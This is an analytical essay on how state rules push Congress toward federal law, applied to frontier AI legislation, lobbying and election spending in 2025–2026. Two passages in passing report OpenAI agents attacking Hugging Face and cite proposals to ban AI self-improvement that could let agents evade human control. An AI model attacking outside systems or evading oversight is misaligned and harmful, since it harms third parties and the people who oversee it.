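The federal chemical safety law of 1976 was so weak that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not successfully defend its ban on most uses of asbestos in court. States began restricting chemicals on their own. California passed a law in 2008 to regulate chemicals in consumer products, and the resulting program began in October 2013.

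The American Prospect (2017) warns about industries that persuade Congress to replace strong state programs with a weak federal one, and cites the chemical industry as an example. Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, made that objection to early versions of a federal chemical bill and helped delay them. Negotiators then agreed to keep existing state restrictions and to block new ones mainly for chemicals that the EPA was studying or had ruled on. Boxer dropped her opposition, the House passed the bill 403–12, and Obama signed it in June 2016.

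The final law gave the EPA stronger powers and required it to review new chemicals before companies could sell them. It therefore strengthened protection in states that had done little, but it also limited what the most active states could do next.

### How long did the laws take?

| Federal law | Main state rule | State rule took effect | Time from state action to federal law | Federal rule compared with state rule |
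|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, October 1965 | California's exhaust limits, triggered June 1964 | 1966 models, on sale from fall 1965 | 16 months; 41 to clear preemption | Similar for large engines, two model years later |
| Appliances, March 1987 | California's refrigerator standards, December 1984 | 1987 and 1992 | 27 months | Weaker than the 1992 step |
| Spam, December 2003 | California's ban, September 2003 | Due January 1, 2004 | 12 weeks | Much weaker |
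| Genetically modified food, July 2016 | Vermont's labeling law, May 2014 | July 1, 2016 | Almost 27 months | Much weaker |
| Chemicals, June 2016 | California's 2008 law, among many others | October 2013 | Almost 8 years | Mixed |

The median time was about 27 months, compared with eight and a half months for the disasters that led to safety laws. State laws seem to lead to federal laws more slowly than disasters do, as one would expect when the pressure comes from rising costs instead of public alarm.

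The date a state rule takes effect is a better guide to when Congress acts than the date the state adopts it. In every case except chemicals, Congress finished its first law within about three months of a major state rule taking effect. The match is less impressive for cars, because the federal law did not clearly preempt California's rule, and for appliances, because Reagan's veto partly explains the timing. Like the disasters, these cases are well known, so they can't supply a base rate.

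### Privacy and data breaches

California passed a broad consumer privacy law in June 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. Technology companies asked Congress for a national law that would preempt it. In 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53–2.

Both committee votes against the bill came from California Democrats. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, objected that it did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law. The sponsors had offered to let California's privacy agency enforce the federal law, but state officials wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak. Neither the full House nor the full Senate voted on it.

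In April 2024 Cantwell and the Republican chair of the House committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, published a new draft privacy bill together. It would have preempted most state privacy laws and let people sue companies that broke the federal one. Business groups disliked the right to sue, and California officials again opposed preemption. Civil rights groups withdrew their support after the sponsors removed protections against discrimination. After Republican leaders objected to the bill, the House committee canceled its June markup shortly before it was due to begin.

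The 53–2 committee vote overstated the bill's chances because it measured support among members who had helped negotiate the text. The Speaker, whose state had the most to lose, and Cantwell, a Senate chair, could still stop the bill. In 2024 Cantwell supported the new draft, but other party leaders blocked it.

Data-breach laws differed from state to state for even longer. California's requirement that companies tell people when hackers steal their data took effect in July 2003. Other states copied it with different deadlines and definitions, and Alabama became the last of the 50 to pass one in March 2018. Congress passed no general law in those 15 years, even after the Equifax breach.

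**Climate.** DeShazo and Freeman's own case also gives a reason for caution about the theory. In 2007 they observed that state climate rules were pushing both industry and environmentalists toward Congress, and explained why federal legislation was likely to include a cap-and-trade system soon, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to pollute. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill 219–212 in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

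Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, attributes the failure to how few states would have gained. He argues that the Clean Air Act of 1970 succeeded because polluted industrial states were already cleaning up, and national standards stopped cleaner states from luring away those states' factories with lax rules. A climate law would have helped the minority of states with plenty of hydroelectric and nuclear power but raised costs in the majority that relied more on coal and gas. If Johnston is right, a national industry's wish for uniform rules isn't enough when most senators expect their own states to lose.

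### Why can companies learn to live with a patchwork?

Much of the cost of a new state law comes at the beginning. Suppose $7 million of the $10 million the refrigerator company spends on each state's rule is a one-time expense for redesigning products and setting up tests. After the first year, eight state rules cost $24 million a year instead of $80 million, so the $60 million federal rule that looked attractive before the state rules took effect now looks expensive. This helps explain why Fu and Phillips-Robins place the best moment for a federal law after state rules have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched.

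Companies can also apply the strictest state's rule everywhere. Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would extend the main rights in California's privacy law to customers nationwide. When state laws differ on how to notify customers of a data breach, a lawyer can keep a list of each state's requirements and tailor the letters to each state. The company pays most of that cost only if it has a breach.

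Companies can also lobby states for laws they find acceptable instead of seeking a federal one. After Virginia passed a privacy law in 2021 that companies found much easier to accept than California's, many states used it as a model. By the end of 2024 about 20 states had broad privacy laws, but a company that complied with California's and Virginia's had already done most of what the others required. A simple count of state laws would therefore have exaggerated the pressure on Congress.

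Large companies may even benefit from a patchwork of state laws. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a rival that earns $100 million and 0.01% for a company that earns $50 billion. The larger company may therefore do little to get rid of the laws, even if it complains about them.

### Which conditions made a federal law more likely?

An approaching state deadline helped push companies to seek federal rules, because they could still avoid much of the cost of complying. California's privacy law also had a deadline, but Congress did not act before it arrived. Companies had 18 months to prepare and could comply without leaving the state or rebuilding their products.

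Differing state laws gave companies a stronger reason to seek federal rules when they could not easily vary a product by state. Spam senders did not know where recipients lived, and food companies shipped the same packages through regional warehouses. Carmakers could build two versions at extra cost, which made California's exemption tolerable, but they resisted a third. In the breach and privacy cases, companies could adjust a letter or a website setting based on a customer's address.

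Congress could override Vermont even though both its senators were opposed, because the state has only one House member and no Vermonter led either chamber. California is much harder to override. It has 52 House seats, enough to defeat most closely contested bills if its members vote together, and in 2022 one of its members was Speaker. Yet no senator voted against the spam bill, which overrode a California law that had not yet taken effect. State officials had not built a program around it, and voters wanted Congress to act on spam.

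When negotiators needed the support of a leading state or its allies, they limited what the state would lose. They gave California a waiver for cars, a backstop for refrigerators and protection for its existing chemical restrictions, and they let states enforce the national nutrition labels. Each concession left companies with less uniformity than they had asked for. Sponsors of federal privacy legislation also offered California a role in enforcement, but the state had more to give up because it already had its own privacy agency and a stricter law, which voters had strengthened in 2020.

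## Are state AI laws making the industry ask Congress to act?

In 2025, much of the AI industry asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI and offered to accept few federal requirements in exchange. California, New York and Illinois then passed laws on frontier AI, and by September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements. This change resembles the bargains that carmakers and food companies once made. But the state AI laws are similar, and a company that can satisfy them all with one set of procedures has less reason to want a federal law.

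### What do the state laws require?

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad frontier AI bill in 2024. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must publish a report when they release a new model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

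Industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). For example, an earlier draft required outside audits, but the final law does not.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the rest closer to California's law. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

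On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both mainly regulate the people who check AI systems. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 will bar anyone not on a state register from auditing AI companies' compliance with state law.

| State law | Key date | Whom it regulates | Main requirement |
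|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 813 (California) | January 1, 2028 | Verification organizations | State approval of independent verifiers |
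| AB 1405 (California) | January 1, 2029 | AI auditors | Registration with the state |

A developer can meet both states' ordinary reporting deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. It can also write one safety framework for both states, much as the refrigerator maker in the previous section could build one model to the strictest standard.

In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) calls the patchwork of state AI laws hypothetical. Illinois based its law on California's and New York's, and its stated aim was to create a national standard through the states. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for state and federal safety laws, but the overlap between the statutes supports Knapp's view.

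The laws could still diverge. New York's new office can add reporting requirements, and California has to decide how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance across the country. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because California would set up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. If New York or Illinois then refused to accept California's registered auditors, a developer might have to pay for the same audit twice. That would be a real patchwork, though a second audit would cost little for a company that spends billions on AI.

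These laws also put a little time pressure on companies to seek a federal law. In earlier cases, Congress often acted around the date a major state rule took effect, and the RAISE Act takes effect two days before the new Congress begins. But companies that have followed SB 53 for a year have already done most of the work needed to comply with the RAISE Act.

### Four attempts to block state laws

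Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to preempt state AI laws through Congress, and President Trump then tried twice more from the White House. None of the four attempts would have put a binding safety duty on frontier developers.

In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill, 215–214, that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate took up the bill under budget reconciliation, which limits non-budget provisions, so Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. That got it past the limits, but he then had to keep the support of nearly every Republican.

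Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions, but she withdrew her support a day later and proposed removing the moratorium altogether. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on July 1, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

Preemption was less unpopular than the vote suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators who favored a moratorium gained nothing by defending it, and even Cruz voted to strike it. Still, the vote shows that preemption without federal rules could not keep the support of 51 senators, let alone 60.

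House leaders next considered adding the measure to the annual defense authorization bill, and Trump publicly urged them to do so. The bill needed votes from both parties, but Democrats objected to the addition, as did some Republicans who wanted states to keep protecting children and workers. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill was not the best place for the measure and that he would look for another.

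On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked two federal agencies to consider using their powers against state rules.

The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. It is right about the president, who cannot repeal a state statute by order. Agencies can sometimes override state law, but only with authority from Congress, which has given none of them clear authority over frontier AI.

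The task force faces a similar difficulty in court. Courts usually set aside a state law when it conflicts with a federal one, but there is no federal frontier AI law for SB 53 to conflict with. The government could argue that California is regulating commerce nationwide. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork from pigs raised mostly in other states.

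The order doesn't seem to have deterred state legislators much. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and six months after that, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

The December order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published in March 2026. It recommended that Congress preempt state laws on AI development but leave states some powers over matters such as child safety, fraud and zoning. It also advised against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. A member of Congress still had to turn these recommendations into a bill and win 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats had little reason to supply those votes, because the proposal offered no new oversight of frontier developers in return.

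Obernolte and Trahan's June draft came closer to a bargain because it combined three years of preemption with federal duties. That made it the first of these efforts that Democrats who wanted regulation had a reason to support.

### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In March 2025 it asked the White House to relieve companies of state AI rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a mandatory federal system. Under that plan, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", Congress would copy the main requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then preempt the states.

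Under the blueprint, large developers would publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors every year. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models before release. But the center could not stop a release, and a company could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Khan (2026) concludes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the requirement would be only as strong as the center's ability to keep pace with new models.

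Khan also found that OpenAI's blueprint describes preemption in far more detail than the tests and definitions that the federal duties depend on. For example, it never defines "severe risk", a term used in its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model is escaping control or speeding up AI research. If Congress enacted the whole package at once, state laws could stop applying years before the federal tests were ready.

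OpenAI went further on September 9, calling for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements and supporting SB 813 and AB 1405. This was the day after Jacob Coxon resigned and seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices urging members to act now, according to Punchbowl News, which LaCasse cites. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that OpenAI would support global standards even if they slowed the advance of its models.

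Anthropic has been more supportive of state laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025, and the company endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. That power is much stronger than any OpenAI's plan would create, though critics objected that a bill Anthropic later circulated was weaker than its proposal.

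Google, Meta and Microsoft have put more of their effort into avoiding differing state rules. In March 2025, Google asked the White House for a federal law on frontier AI that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Meta then set up its own political committees to support friendly candidates in state elections. Microsoft hasn't always opposed federal oversight, since it proposed in 2023 that the most capable models be licensed. Google and Meta promised outside audits at the White House in September 2026, but that doesn't mean they want Congress to require them.

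The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in many small AI companies and some large ones. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, have pursued their aims mostly through campaign spending. Each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

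OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave the network another $25 million. The money was their own, but the donation made OpenAI's requests to Congress for mandatory rules harder to interpret, because Brockman was paying for a campaign against politicians who had written such rules.

### What did the campaign money achieve?

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Leading the Future's main opponent was Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit it donated to from spending the money on elections, but Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

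The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything the networks spent on primaries.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence about whether voters wanted regulation. It also doesn't show that Leading the Future's money worked, because more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. Other politicians might still conclude that writing a strict AI law is dangerous.

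After the primary, the networks largely avoided close races. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The most the industry spent on a close race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican running for the Senate, who lost. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had used the industry's support against her by calling her "Data Center Darline".

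Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, which suggests that a good year for Democrats mattered more than the candidates' views on AI. In one Florida district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won even though Public First spent more than three times as much on the Republican. Taken alone, that race would support the opposite conclusion from the one in South Carolina.

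A super PAC can also influence Congress without changing any election, because members may avoid a fight with a group that could spend millions against them. The crypto industry tried this first, and AI donors copied it. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto's main network advertised a 92% success rate, which it achieved by backing many candidates who were going to win anyway. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White thinks losses like these weaken the fear that gave the super PACs much of their power.

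Leading the Future also has less money to threaten anyone with. It began with about $100 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely 2026) reports, based on internal messages, that pressure from employees forced the reversal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

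The network could recover before 2028 if Andreessen and Horowitz donated more. For now, members of Congress who support a frontier AI bill have less reason to fear the network than they did in early 2026.

### Oversight, or relief from the states?

A company that supports a bill combining federal duties with preemption of state laws may want only one of the two. It might dislike regulation but accept the federal duties to avoid state laws, or it might want federal regulation and accept preemption to win votes for the bill. Its reaction to either part alone is better evidence of what it wants.

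The 2025 moratorium would have preempted state AI laws without creating federal oversight. Anthropic opposed it, while lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft supported it. Those three companies therefore wanted relief from state laws even if no federal oversight replaced them. OpenAI also prioritized relief in its March 2025 request, offering only voluntary cooperation in return.

State safety laws impose duties on AI companies without relieving them of others, so Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is good evidence that it wants some oversight for its own sake. However, SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework. OpenAI's support for SB 813 and AB 1405 is weaker evidence, because both mostly regulate auditors and OpenAI gave up little by backing them.

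OpenAI's September appeal is harder to explain as an attempt to avoid state laws, because the company also endorsed new ones in California. It had just suffered an embarrassing accident, so it may have wanted to look responsible or to help shape a law it thought was coming. It may also want rules that bind its competitors, so that it doesn't fall behind them by testing carefully.

These motives lead companies to negotiate differently. A company that wants to bind its rivals should keep supporting a bill after Congress makes it stricter, as long as it applies to everyone. One that mainly wants good publicity can praise the idea of a law while objecting to each actual bill. OpenAI's response to the revised FRONTIER Act would be a useful test of its motives, because the bill would give the company mandatory national rules without overriding stronger state laws.

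### Would a floor drive the industry away?

Trahan's revised bill sets a floor, and a simple example shows why companies might object.

Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year complying with state laws, and a federal law would cost it $60 million. If the federal law is a ceiling that states cannot exceed, the developer spends $60 million in total. If it is a floor that states can add to, most of the federal compliance work also meets state requirements, so the developer spends perhaps $65 million. The difference is only $5 million, and on these figures the developer should oppose both versions, since either would cost more than the state laws alone.

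Now suppose there is a 25% chance that a state will pass a much harsher law that delays new models and costs the developer another $200 million a year. The expected cost of having no federal law rises to $70 million ($20 million + 0.25 × $200 million). The ceiling still costs $60 million, so the developer should support it. The floor costs $115 million, because the harsh state law remains possible.

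Most of a ceiling's value to a company therefore comes from the future state laws it would prevent. A floor would be more attractive if it made those laws less likely. If a strong federal law satisfied state legislators and cut the chance of a harsh state law from 25% to 5%, the floor would cost $75 million. That is close enough to $70 million that a company might accept it for other reasons, such as holding its rivals to the same rules.

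A federal floor can also reduce duplication if states cooperate. SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident report in place of a state report when the federal rule is at least as strict. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline, a developer might need to file only one report. Companies would prefer a guarantee, because California could decide not to accept the federal report.

The case for a bargain is that each side has something the other wants. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte's July bill offered companies uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The bill also offered audits and emergency powers to supporters of regulation. If Democrats refuse to preempt any state laws, Republicans can no longer present the bill as relief for business, and companies that were willing to lobby for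 it may do nothing or quietly help the senators who want to block it.

But preemption also loses votes in Congress. Knapp observes that legislators and industry lobbyists have begun to see it as a losing issue with voters, and more than 250 state lawmakers opposed the federal efforts. A ceiling might win over companies and some Republicans while driving away Democrats and safety groups, as the June draft did. Company support helps pass a bill only if it persuades senators whom the ceiling hasn't already driven away.

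A temporary federal ceiling on state rules that began only once the federal duties were working would probably suit both sides better than a permanent ceiling or only a federal floor. But neither side has been under enough pressure to settle for it, because the similar state laws now in force cost companies little to follow and Democrats don't have to act to keep them.

A state could change that by passing the kind of law New York abandoned in 2025, one that could stop a dangerous model from being released. Developers could not comply by filing another report, and they could hardly stay out of California or New York to avoid the law. If it had a set start date, companies would have a reason to bargain before then, and their lobbyists would have a much stronger reason to accept federal oversight in exchange for a limit on what states can require.

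## How much does a change of party control matter?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. From January 2027, they will run the committees and set the schedule, and they mostly want stronger rules for AI. But President Trump stays in office until January 2029, and political scientists have long disagreed about how much Congress can do when the other party holds the White House.

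### Do majorities get their laws?

From 1947 through 1990, Congress passed an average of 12.8 important laws per two-year term under unified government and 11.7 under divided government, in which one party holds the presidency and the other holds at least one chamber. These averages come from David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991), which identified 267 important laws using journalists' end-of-session reviews and the later judgments of policy specialists. Mayhew was testing the assumption, once common among scholars, that divided government caused deadlock.

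Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) offers an explanation. If all 100 senators were lined up by how much AI oversight they want, from most to least, a bill that the president supports would need the support of the 60th senator, and a bill that he vetoes would need the support of the 67th. The 51st senator, whose party affiliation decides who holds the majority, has no special power over the result. An election therefore matters only as far as it changes what the senators in the 60th and 67th positions want. Krehbiel compared this model with Mayhew's list and found that divided government had little further effect once he allowed for shifts in these pivotal members.

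The model places every position in the dispute on a single line, but AI oversight needs at least two, because a senator can want both strict federal duties and preemption of state laws. This gives negotiators more possible trades than the model allows, but also more ways to lose votes they already had.

For *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee collected about 250 priorities that majority parties had announced between 1985 and 2018. They drew these from leaders' opening speeches and from the low bill numbers that leaders reserve for their main proposals. The majorities failed completely on about half of the priorities. Parties that also held the White House did only somewhat better, and most of the successful bills had substantial support from the minority.

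In *Stalemate* (2003), Sarah Binder reached a gloomier conclusion than Mayhew, finding more deadlock under divided government and when the House and Senate disagreed on policy. Mayhew had counted laws without considering how many problems Congress was trying to solve. Binder used New York Times editorials to list the prominent issues of each Congress, then calculated the share that ended without a law. By this measure, a Congress that passed twelve laws would have left 40% of issues unresolved if it faced 20, but 70% if it faced 40. In a later update, almost three-quarters of the prominent issues of 2011 and 2012 ended in deadlock.

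Binder's measure is the more useful one for a forecast about a single subject because it includes bills that failed, though it depends on what one newspaper's editors thought important. In 1997, George Edwards, Andrew Barrett and Jeffrey Peake found that presidents oppose important bills more often under divided government, and that the bills they oppose usually fail. So a Democratic Congress may pass many laws under Trump in 2027 and 2028, but Mayhew's average is little help in predicting whether a bill Trump dislikes will pass.

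### How many Republicans would a bill need?

By December 4, Democrats had won 260 House seats, 87 more than Republicans, with two races still uncalled (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, Time). With the last Senate seat settled, they will have 56 senators to the Republicans' 44 (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). The 56 include the independents Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Angus King of Maine.

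The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every Democrat supported it and every member voted. The figures for the earlier Congress use the seats each party won in 2024.

| Goal | Republicans needed, 2025–26 | Republicans needed, 2027–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 3 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 13 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 75 | 28 to 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 20 | 11 |

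Four Republican senators is a small number, and Josh Hawley, Ted Cruz, John Thune and John Kennedy, who all worked on some kind of AI safety bill in 2026, will still be in the Senate. But Democrats would have trouble writing one bill that suited all of them. Hawley wants federal testing, Kennedy tried to pass only a kill switch that companies would control, and Cruz and Thune were negotiating a draft that would have overridden state laws. If Thune and Cruz did support a bill, though, other Republicans would probably follow.

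Overriding a veto is much harder, because about one in six House Republicans and one in four Senate Republicans would have to vote against their own president. Republicans who survive a bad election also tend to hold safe seats, where they may worry more about a primary challenger backed by Trump than about a Democrat.

Some Democrats might also vote no. Inquisitr's *Mary Peltola beats Dan Sullivan as Democrats clinch 56-44 Senate majority* (2026) notes that eight of the nine seats the party gained are in states Trump carried in 2024. Each Democrat who opposes a bill raises the number of Republicans it needs by one, so with three defections it would need seven Republicans to end a filibuster and 14 to override a veto. Outside the Beltway's *Democrats Win 56 Senate Seats* (2026) raised the possibility that John Fetterman of Pennsylvania would leave the party, though it expected him to stay.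 His leaving would change the party totals but not necessarily his vote on AI.

The House majority leaves more room for disagreement. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, could lose 42 Democrats and still pass a bill without Republican votes. In a narrowly divided House, a handful of members can hold up a bill to get what they want, but that will be harder in 2027.

### What does the majority control?

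A change of party control most immediately changes who decides which bills get a hearing, a markup and a vote. Mike Johnson could have kept any Senate deal off the House floor in 2026. Jeffries will have that power in 2027, and supporters of an AI bill will no longer need a discharge petition to get around a hostile Speaker. In the Senate, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal will have to ask Democratic leaders instead of Republican ones for a vote on their testing bill, and those leaders must also find time for nominations, spending bills and their voters' other priorities.

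Committee chairs may matter even more. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Cruz as chair. She opposes preemption under a weak federal standard, so as chair she could start from a draft with strong federal duties and make Republicans ask for preemption as a concession. But she could also block a compromise that had 60 votes. As chair in 2022, she helped stop the federal privacy bill.

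Cruz will have less control over the text, but his support will matter more. In September, when the two parties had not agreed on a text, he could delay a markup. From January, if he refuses to negotiate, he could end up voting on a bill that Democrats wrote without him. He might still refuse if he expects a filibuster or a veto to stop the bill.

Chairs can also investigate. Most House committees let the chair issue subpoenas without the minority's consent, while Senate committees usually require either the senior minority member's agreement or a committee vote. A House chair could demand the instructions that OpenAI gave its agents before they attacked Hugging Face, or the details of the voluntary framework that the White House has not published. The administration could resist a subpoena and prolong the dispute in court. Companies have weaker grounds to refuse, so hearings are more likely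 to produce new facts about the companies than about the White House.

Hearings helped some of the earlier safety laws pass. Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years investigating drug companies when the news about thalidomide broke, and he had a bill ready to revise. If Democrats use 2027 to build a record and agree on a text, they could act faster after a serious AI accident than the Senate did in September 2026. But investigations can quickly become partisan. Hearings that focus on Trump's dealings with AI companies might please Democratic voters but make it harder for four Republican senators to cooperate.

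### What are Democrats planning?

AI became part of the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced on November 12 that he would challenge Chuck Schumer of New York, who had led the party in the Senate for a decade. A week later, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates asking for a "day-one plan" on AI regulation (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked them to support outside evaluators, protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

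Van Hollen made AI one of his main arguments against Schumer. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reports that he wanted mandatory safeguards, legal liability for harm caused by AI products, and new Senate procedures to keep bills from stalling when powerful companies oppose them. In his reply to Hickenlooper, he went further and called for mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies and a ban on self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) quotes a Schumer spokesperson, who answered that the senator had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda to "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation but gave no details about testing, audits or state law.

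Schumer defeated Van Hollen for Democratic leader on December 1 by 38 votes to 12, according to Senate sources cited in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026). The result is weak evidence of how far Democrats want to go on AI. The ballot was secret, and *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (MPR News, 2026) reports that the two men agree on most issues. Senators were also choosing between an experienced leader and a new one, and some were negotiating over committee seats at the time.

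Schumer's record shows that a majority leader's interest in AI doesn't guarantee a law. In 2023, while leading the Senate, he held a series of closed forums on AI with company leaders, researchers and advocates, and in 2024 he and three other senators published a roadmap for legislation. A Democratic president would probably have signed a moderate safety bill then. But Republicans held the House, the roadmap left the details to committees, and Congress passed no frontier AI oversight law. The risks are much more visible now, and Schumer has made a more specific promise.

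Several Democrats want a new committee on AI. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026)). Ruben Gallego of Arizona made a similar request, and his office listed subjects for the committee ranging from national security to elections and energy use. Hickenlooper's version would have the resources to follow the technology and would work alongside existing committees. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with the House, because AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate. By late November, Democrats were openly debating which approach would produce rules fastest (Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026)).

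A single panel could hire technical staff and keep AI bills from contradicting each other. But leaders would have to agree on its members and powers, and existing chairs rarely like to give up jurisdiction. The House had this argument over climate change in 2007. John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, said that select committees were as useful as "feathers on a fish", and Speaker Nancy Pelosi agreed to create one without the power to write legislation. The cap-and-trade bill that the House passed in 2009 came from Energy and Commerce, after Democrats had replaced Dingell as chair.

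A select committee can move quickly if leaders give it real power. In 2002 the House let one assemble the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security, and it finished in about a month. But President George W. Bush wanted that bill, and House Republican leaders sat on the committee. An AI committee that could only hold hearings would probably delay a law if existing committees waited for its findings, and otherwise have little effect on when the law passed.

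Democrats also have to agree with each other. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in June that some wanted to compromise with Republicans while others wanted sweeping regulation. A House Democratic panel that included Ted Lieu of California was already considering which AI policies to pursue if the party won. The division mattered less when Democrats were in the minority, because they could settle for a statement of principles, but a majority has to agree on the text of a bill. A ban on AI self-improvement might unite many Democrats but lose the Republican votes needed to pass a bill.

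### Would the president sign?

Van Hollen's plan to change Senate procedures suggests one way Democrats might pass an AI bill in the Senate without Republican votes. If nearly all Democratic senators agreed, they could abolish the filibuster for legislation by majority vote. They would still need 11 Republican senators to override a veto, so the change would achieve little before 2029 as long as Trump opposed the bill.

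Presidents sometimes accept laws they have resisted, and Congress sometimes overrides their vetoes. The cases in the table are well-known ones, so they can't show how often either happens.

| Bill | President's objection | Key votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water, 1987 | Reagan: too expensive | 401–26 and 86–14 to override | Became law over the veto |
| Children's health insurance, 2007 | George W. Bush: expanded government coverage too far | 273–156 in the House to override | Veto held |
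| Lawsuits over the September 11 attacks, 2016 | Obama: could invite lawsuits against Americans abroad | 348–77 and 97–1 to override | Became law over the veto |
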